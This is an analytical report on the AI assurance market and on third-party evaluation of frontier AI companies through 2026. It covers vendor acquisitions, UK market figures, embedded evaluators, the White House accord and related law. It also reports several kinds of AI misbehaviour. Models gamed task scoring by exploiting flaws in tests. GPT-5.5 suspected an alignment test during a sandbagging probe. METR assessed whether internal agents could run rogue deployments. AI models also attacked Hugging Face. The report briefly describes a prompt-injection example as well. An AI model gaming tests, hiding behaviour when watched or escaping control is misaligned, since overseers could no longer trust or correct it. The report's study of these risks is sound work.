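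One ruling in the case may change how companies buy bias tests. The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's own testing, and on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. A public fact sheet saying that Workday tests for bias did not remove the protection.

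O'Neil had lost sales because clients feared that an audit would create evidence against them. Privilege reduces that fear. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of a $2 million finding gave the audit an expected legal cost of $400,000. If privilege leaves plaintiffs only a one-in-ten chance of obtaining such a finding, the expected cost falls to $40,000. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of testing.

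The same statistician might do the same calculations for a law firm instead of the vendor's product team, but the results would stay private and so would no longer provide assurance. A company that later wanted to use a favourable result in its defence would probably have to disclose the test behind it.

### From bias to governance and security

While lawmakers were retreating, many fairness vendors were changing owners or products. The table follows six of them.

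| Company | Earlier fairness offer | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | Hiring games checked against the four-fifths rule | Harver, a hiring-software company, bought it in 2022 |
| TruEra | Software to explain models and check them for errors and bias | Snowflake, a cloud-data company, bought its platform in 2024 |
| Robust Intelligence | Automated tests for model failures, including unfair results | Cisco bought it in 2024 |
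| FairNow | Bias tests and compliance software | AuditBoard, a risk-software company, agreed to buy it |
| Credo AI | Fairness assessment and governance software | Governance platform that also covers AI agents |
| Holistic AI | Bias audits and risk software | Governance platform that also covers AI agents |

The FairNow announcement shows how far the vocabulary had moved away from fairness. Help Net Security's *AuditBoard expands AI compliance with FairNow acquisition and Accelerate launch* describes risk assessments, automated compliance and a register of a company's AI systems. It mentions fairness only once, in a list of areas that risk frameworks cover, and never mentions bias. FairNow's chief executive, Guru Sethupathy, called governance "the key enabler in the age of AI".

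The announcement also gives customers a different reason to buy. It cites NIST's framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and the EU AI Act, of which only the last is a law, and does not mention New York's audit requirement. This is a seller's account of what customers need, but it suggests that AuditBoard saw more money in helping a company manage all its AI than in testing one hiring tool.

Cisco now describes Robust Intelligence purely as a security company, crediting it with pioneering AI security and creating the first "AI Firewall", software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs while a model is running. Cisco's page on the company lists research on extracting training data from chatbots and on defeating their safeguards, but none on discrimination. Robust Intelligence could keep most of its methods through this change because it had tested for many kinds of failure from the start.

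TruEra had a closer connection to fairness. Its co-founder Anupam Datta had helped show in 2015 that Google displayed adverts for highly paid jobs more often to simulated men than to simulated women. When Snowflake announced its purchase of TruEra in May 2024, it emphasised monitoring applications built on large language models. A bank that had used TruEra to compare loan approvals might now use similar software to check whether a chatbot's answers matched the documents it was supposed to consult.

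The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 explains much of this. Companies that had a few scoring models soon had many employees using chatbots, and then agents that could send emails or change records. An impact ratio is useful for a tool that selects people, but it can't measure whether an agent leaks a customer's file. A governance platform can record the impact ratio along with many other entries.

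The dates are also evidence against repeal as the main cause. Harver bought pymetrics before New York began enforcing its law, and Snowflake and Cisco made their purchases before the executive order of April 2025. Colorado had just passed its act when Snowflake announced its deal. The buyers may have foreseen the political change, but fairness requirements still seemed to be growing when they bought.

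### Security firms fetch higher prices

Cisco was one of several companies that bought firms that protect AI systems from attack. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases within 18 months. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, and Cisco an estimated $500 million for Robust Intelligence. The eight prices total about $2.5 billion, though several are estimates.

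These firms look for problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If a recruiter's AI assistant opens a résumé containing the hidden line "recommend this candidate", it may follow that instruction. A security tester tries many versions of the attack and counts how often it works. Bias tests also run large numbers of cases through a system, and a company could buy both kinds of test from the same supplier.

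However, attack protection and bias audits have different buyers. A company's head of security usually buys protection against attacks, has a regular budget for it and can point to the cost of past breaches. A bias audit more often depended on a lawyer, a personnel department or a responsible-AI team, and many of those teams no longer existed. An attack also harms the company itself, while a biased tool harms people the company may never hear from again. Forrester's prices are therefore poor evidence that fairness budgets moved to security, and most of that money was probably new.

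High purchase prices don't necessarily mean the vendors had large sales either. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted expert staff, a quicker way into the market and an answer for customers who asked about AI. Small vendors had reason to sell because it is hard for a small company to meet every country's requirements while its customers' budgets are under pressure.

### When a developer buys its tester

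In March 2026, the frontier AI company OpenAI also agreed to buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. Promptfoo's software lets businesses find and fix security problems in AI systems during development. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and managing AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

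The purchase gives customers and regulators less reason to rely on Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI models, even if the software stays the same. As an outside company, Promptfoo could have examined an OpenAI model as a contractor, in a second-party audit. Once OpenAI owns it, the same examination is a first-party audit. OpenAI may well get better tests, though, because the testers can see unreleased systems and talk to the engineers who can fix them.

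A subtler problem is that even tests a customer runs itself can depend on the vendor. Suppose a bank builds an agent on OpenAI's platform and uses Promptfoo to attack it 1,000 times, and ten attacks succeed. OpenAI now supplies the model, the platform and the collection of attacks. The 1% success rate could mean that the agent is robust, or that the collection lacks attacks that OpenAI's models handle badly. The bank can find out only by using somebody else's attacks as well. It helps that Promptfoo had published its core software openly, because outsiders can inspect the tests and add to them, as they could with IBM's and Microsoft's fairness toolkits.

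Rival developers have another reason for caution, since a company owned by OpenAI would be an awkward choice to examine unreleased models from Google or Anthropic. Each such purchase could therefore leave fewer experienced testers whom the whole industry would accept.

Ownership by a security company reduces testers' independence less. Cisco doesn't compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models, so its testers can be fairly independent of the companies that do. But they are not independent of Cisco's own AI products, and they have an interest in finding problems that Cisco's software can block. AuditBoard's software mostly helps companies examine themselves, so its purchase of FairNow added to the supply of first-party checks.

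New York's rule on auditor independence would bar an OpenAI subsidiary from auditing a hiring tool that OpenAI sells. No equivalent rule covers the tests that security companies run, so customers must find out for themselves who owns the tester.

### What the British count includes

The most detailed official measurement of the market comes from Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in.

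The department commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to size the market. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewed 30 more, and held focus groups with 35 members of the public. The count sorts suppliers into four types:

| Type of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
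| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |
| Total | 524 | 100% |

Only the 84 specialised companies, all based in the UK, resemble the firms that sold bias audits. DSIT attributes £360 million of the GVA to them. Most of the others have different main businesses. The count includes providers of training, advice and help with procedures as well as technical tools, so it puts a consultant who writes an AI policy in the same market as an auditor who calculates impact ratios. It excludes charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services, although academics carried out some of the most thorough audits, including the one of pymetrics.

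A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that firms providing independent checks were a relatively small part of the total. It also put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, which implies that about two-thirds of the 524 are based abroad. It described the quality of what the firms sell as "currently unclear" and reported that no body approved by the national accreditation service was certifying AI assurance skills.

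A government study in 2023 found 17 specialised firms, and a later count found 84. Some of that growth is probably real, but the two searches, a year or two apart, may have used different definitions, and a young company can easily add "AI assurance" to its website. Both counts came before the federal retreat in the United States, so they can't show whether the retreat reduced demand.

The forecasts vary even more. In 2024 Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projected £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035 if the growth of the previous five years, about 18% a year, continued. The 2025 roadmap raised the figure to more than £18.8 billion if companies overcame the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The threefold difference comes mostly from assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI, and neither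 figure is much evidence of demand for fairness work.

In DSIT's survey, 98% of British business leaders were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. These figures measure familiarity rather than purchases, but they suggest that a seller would find it easier to offer a bank "risk management" that includes a fairness check than a bias audit alone.

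### Whether demand fell or moved

DSIT's research contains one clear sign that laws create demand beyond their borders. It cites a study by Britain's digital regulators suggesting that more UK buyers of assurance were looking to the EU AI Act and New York's bias-audit law when they chose services, although Britain had no equivalent law. Narrowing a prominent foreign law could therefore reduce sellers' UK sales, but nobody has published the figures that would show this.

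Colorado can't show whether a legal requirement increased software sales. Its 2024 act never took effect, so any purchases it prompted were made in preparation, and companies may have used the same software for the EU's rules. A fair test would compare sales in Colorado with sales in similar states before and after May 2026. For the United States as a whole, the only evidence is still the conflicting impressions of a few advisers.

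Demand for separate bias audits was probably small before legal requirements shrank, and vendors seem to have already begun building their businesses on something broader. Repeal in Colorado removed growth they might have had there, but not an established trade. Some of the work has probably moved to lawyers, who can keep the results private, and some to governance platforms, where fairness is one of many risks. Most DSIT respondents who bought assurance did so to protect their reputation. Buyers with that motive still have a reason to buy assurance after a repeal, but they can choose assurance for whatever risk worries the public most at the time.

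Public money has shifted in the same direction. The British roadmap announced an £11 million fund for new methods of AI assurance, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The fund focuses on risks from "high-capability AI systems", so a firm that can only calculate impact ratios would struggle to win a grant.

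## 2023 to December 2026: Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

Only a few companies build the kind of AI system that Britain's new fund is meant for. The outsiders who examine those systems are mostly small research groups, some of which charge nothing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the people who ran them. The companies ran 68% themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. Their money comes from a small set of donors, companies and governments, and some are funded by the developers they help evaluate. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

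### Who assesses the companies

METR, the non-profit that grew out of the early tests of GPT-4, is the most prominent assessor. Others specialise in one kind of risk.

| Assessor | What it examines | Type and funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task models can complete, whether they could escape a company's control, companies' risk reports | US non-profit; lives on donations |
| Apollo Research | Whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers | Began on charitable grants; now also offers monitoring software |
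| Transluce | How models behave, and how well companies' own alignment tests capture it | US non-profit |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains and runs | Company with private investors |
| SecureBio | Whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster | US non-profit |
| Irregular | Whether models can carry out cyberattacks | Company with private investors |
| AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | British government |
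| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Similar risks, with a focus on national security | US government |

Britain's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its job as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Companies choose whether to cooperate. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026, and that people in Britain feared only the US government would get to review frontier models.

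Large professional firms have been slower to enter this field. Deloitte, EY and PwC said in 2025 that they were preparing AI assurance services. Schellman, a smaller accounting and certification firm, issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of the Big Four accounting firms is on the lists of evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2026, though Anthropic's list includes the consultancy Accenture. Commercial testers can also lose their outside status, as Promptfoo did when OpenAI bought it.

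### What the tests measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. It is hard to measure accurately. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first gave a result of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

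Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on tests. It indicated to the model that high scores might lead the company to block its release or train the ability out of it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these trials its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control trials. A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, so the correct answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

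A third problem is that test results depend on how much computing the tester allows. When the British institute raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who sets a low limit could therefore report in good faith that a model lacks an ability it has.

Based on these cases, OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The technical argument is sound, but a company under assessment is then telling its assessors how to begin. The advice does not cover how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned.

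The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the largest developers, describes a limited role for outside assessors. It says they can confirm a company's claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise, "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). These functions support the company's own assessment but give outsiders no say over release.

METR carried out a broader assessment in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had previously had. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run without the company's permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have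 made them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months.

Testing a finished model could not have answered METR's question, because the answer depends on how the company monitors its agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that the most serious dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

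### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in what the auditor can establish and how much access the work needs.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system | Leans heavily on information the company provides | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
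| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Enough to check what the company has not mentioned | Not yet feasible |

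At higher levels, an auditor needs more access to the model's internal workings and training, the company's allocation of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and staff for interviews.

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it uses internally. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the company's description of the monitor and attack a copy of it. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could also question engineers and search a sample of records for agents that the monitor missed. At the top of the scale, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out a hidden group of agents that appear in no record.

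An audit's conclusion may be worthless if the company replaces its monitor the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and they might be paid or otherwise supported to do such audits. Their interest is fairly open, and the scale also shows the limits of their own current work by placing it near the bottom.

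### September 2026: pledges and an accord

After the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, the heads of several frontier companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their laboratories. Anthropic was the first to commit to this. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also endorsed embedded evaluation.

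Evaluators quickly tried to define the term before the companies did. On 18 September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Most signatories came from AI safety and academic computer science, but Joy Buolamwini and Rumman Chowdhury were among them. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
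2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may only delay and redact to protect a short list of interests, such as trade secrets and public safety.
4. The company may not punish them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure if it tries.
5. They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

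Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four subjects it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer-security researchers have long accepted similar delays, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. When a finding concerns the company's conduct, there may be nothing to patch, so a delay is more of a problem.

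President Trump announced the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a voluntary statement of principles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors.

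The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The deadlines that followed suggest these were an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, technical controls, and review by an independent board committee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the second as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". This is a loose requirement, because an evaluator may run one test and report the score.

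### Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it was embedding people because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders could see the evidence and tell the public what they concluded.

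OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether hard testing can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

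Goodfire, by contrast, will monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so readers can compare them with the evaluators' own minimum terms.

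| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to senior staff doing similar work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None that depends on findings | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redaction | Temporary, for a short list of reasons | OpenAI may request removal of trade secrets and "other non-public information" |
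| Unreleased models | No general exception | Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | A board safety committee gets the full report, and Transluce can approach it directly |

Transluce does well on payment and access to the board. The restrictions in the third and fourth rows are more serious. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to request redactions of non-public information could cover most of a report. The rule on unreleased models keeps from the public the systems that embedding was supposed to open up. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, though the stated grounds are security,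 confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or records that show the gap. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

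Critics focused on how far the program fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. That protects secrets, but it would also discourage employees from reporting problems quietly. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees that autumn.

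OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has told Transluce that it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz accepts that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer its four questions.

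### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments, agreed with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan's list, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

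OpenAI and Anthropic named assessors before these dates were set. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting the accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. A company can therefore fulfil the commitment with a pilot that covers part of its work. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December, so its staff will still be there when the deadline passes.

Nvidia is an odd fit because it is mainly a chipmaker, although it also releases models. Its auditor may learn little about the risks of selling hardware from tests developed for a laboratory's most capable system. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build large models, are not among the six.

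### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even independent, thorough assessments may change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is a systematic attempt to find out whether they have any effect. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

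The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the outside finding.

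The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did little more. The researchers could document that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, which includes flaws that a company repaired quietly or without crediting the person who found them. It may therefore overstate how many warnings companies ignored. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a documented response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the headline figure would still have been 86%. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, because a detailed account of a repaired safeguard may help someone attack the next one.

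But customers and regulators, like the researchers, can't see an unannounced repair. If assessment is meant to let outsiders rely on a company's claims, the lack of a public response is itself a failure. Casper has argued elsewhere for more outside access, including as a co-author of Brundage's paper, and the study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up like those in the food, drug and transport industries. Those views don't affect the count, though they may have influenced judgements about which responses were "proportionate".

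All the findings in the sample also predate embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company and can check whether a repair took place. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed that METR will return to the same system, which would let it see how many of those vulnerabilities remain.

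### How independent the assessors are

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the pressure that Cathy O'Neil described, when clients wouldn't hire an auditor who insisted on publishing, but METR still depends on the companies for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, but readers can't know what it would have written without that requirement.

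METR's treatment of Anthropic is evidence on the other side. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the harsh review evidently didn't end the relationship. One case can't show how other companies would react, or how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a launch.

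A ban on company money can't fully separate the AI safety field from the companies, because personal ties are harder to remove. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes frontier auditing. Two of the largest donors to AI safety research, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The defence of these ties is that almost nobody else knows how to do the work. Somebody who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for and is less likely to notice an evasive answer.

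OpenAI's terms cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture counts as independent under these criteria because Anthropic accounts for very little of its income. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture would therefore have trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, which rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI, is partly owned by one of its investors, Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

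Evelyn Aswad is a law professor who sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and finances to review its content decisions. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, which published the article, sums up her answer as a call for more work towards a viable, effective and transparent system. Anthropic chose its evaluators, wrote the criteria for their independence and can end the arrangement. It has also gone further than any law required and promised publication, but this depends on its continued goodwill.

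A more radical objection is that these evaluations help the companies even when honest. In aviation or medicine, the manufacturer has to show that a product is safe before selling it. If a few evaluators must instead show that a model is dangerous, within six weeks and on the company's equipment, finding nothing starts to look like proof of safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. That returns the initial burden of proof to the company, but only if a failed claim has consequences.

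### What the law requires

European rules come closest to making outside assessment compulsory. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows developers to do so in-house. Signatories of a code of practice published in July 2025 also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each such model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

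The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, all of which can make their results less reliable. The European Commission has more power than a private evaluator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, and it can appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf.

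California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required annual independent audits from 2026.

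New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and applies from January 2027. As signed, neither state's law requires frontier companies to hire an auditor, although New York City requires employers who use a covered hiring tool to have one.

### Insurance as a source of demand

Insurers could make audits necessary without a statute. An insurer that covers losses caused by AI wants to know how likely those losses are and may charge less after a good audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a technical standard, audits against it and insurance for businesses that use AI agents. Two of its staff are among Brundage's co-authors.

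Suppose a business has a 2% chance each year that an AI agent will cause a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the insurer concludes from an audit that the true chance is 1%, the premium could fall by about $50,000, so an audit that costs less than that would pay for itself.

Insurance works less well for the disasters that worry frontier evaluators most. An insurer with $10 billion in capital would go bankrupt whether a catastrophe cost $20 billion or $500 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between the two. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

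## How well the fairness market predicts the safety market

Insurance might one day give many businesses a reason to buy AI safety audits, but as of December 2026 most of the demand for outside assessment comes from a few developers. The market for bias audits was structured differently, and the table compares the two using New York City's law because it is the best-documented case.

| | Bias audits in New York City | Safety assessment of frontier companies |
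|---|---|---|
| Possible buyers | Thousands of employers, and their software vendors | Six companies under the White House accord, plus a few other developers |
| Who pays | The employer or the vendor | Mostly donors, governments and the developers |
| What compels it | A city law with little enforcement | A voluntary accord, and a European code for companies that sign it |
| Agreed measure | The impact ratio | None |
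| Who can read the result | Anyone who finds the web page | The company in full, the public after redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | Nothing under the law itself, but possible lawsuits | Whatever the company decides |

An auditor with many clients has less to lose by offending one of them. If an audit firm has 40 clients who all pay the same fee, losing one over a harsh report cuts its income by 2.5%. An assessor that works with two frontier companies loses half its access if one of them ends the arrangement. Thousands of employers could have supported many audit firms with dozens of clients each, but few employers bought audits. Frontier companies also depend on their assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, so a company that loses a respected assessor can't easily find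 another.

Many safety assessors rely on donations, so the size of the field depends on donors' priorities. Weak sales of bias audits are therefore a poor guide to how many safety assessors can survive. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers and an industry levy, but don't yet recommend any because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

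The city law and the accord both call for an auditor, but neither sets a result the company must achieve. The law provides for fines. A company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation and its relations with the government, so demand for auditors under the accord may last only as long as the public and the White House stay interested.

Bias audits became cheap because they had an agreed measure, the impact ratio, which a simple program can calculate. The measure also let outsiders spot mistakes. Safety assessors have to design many of their own tests, which keeps their skills valuable but makes it hard to compare companies and recognise careless assessors. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but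 disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should accredit practitioners.

The last two rows of the table are connected. Fear of lawsuits gave employers a reason to fix a bad tool, but also to publish nothing. A near miss inside an AI laboratory usually gives nobody grounds to sue. Frontier companies may therefore fear audits less than employers did, but they are under less legal pressure to act on the findings.

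### Audits that expire

In both markets, an audit describes an AI system on a particular date, but AI systems keep changing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long a bias audit of a language model stays accurate. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less famous one in the same country. Each run of a model took 5,400 queries. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 queries in all to models from five companies.

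Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Given identical prompts, it now favoured founders from elite universities by about €13,000 on average, down from €17,000, or by 0.37 standard deviations, down from 0.47. A premium of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American ones disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was almost unchanged at 0.38.

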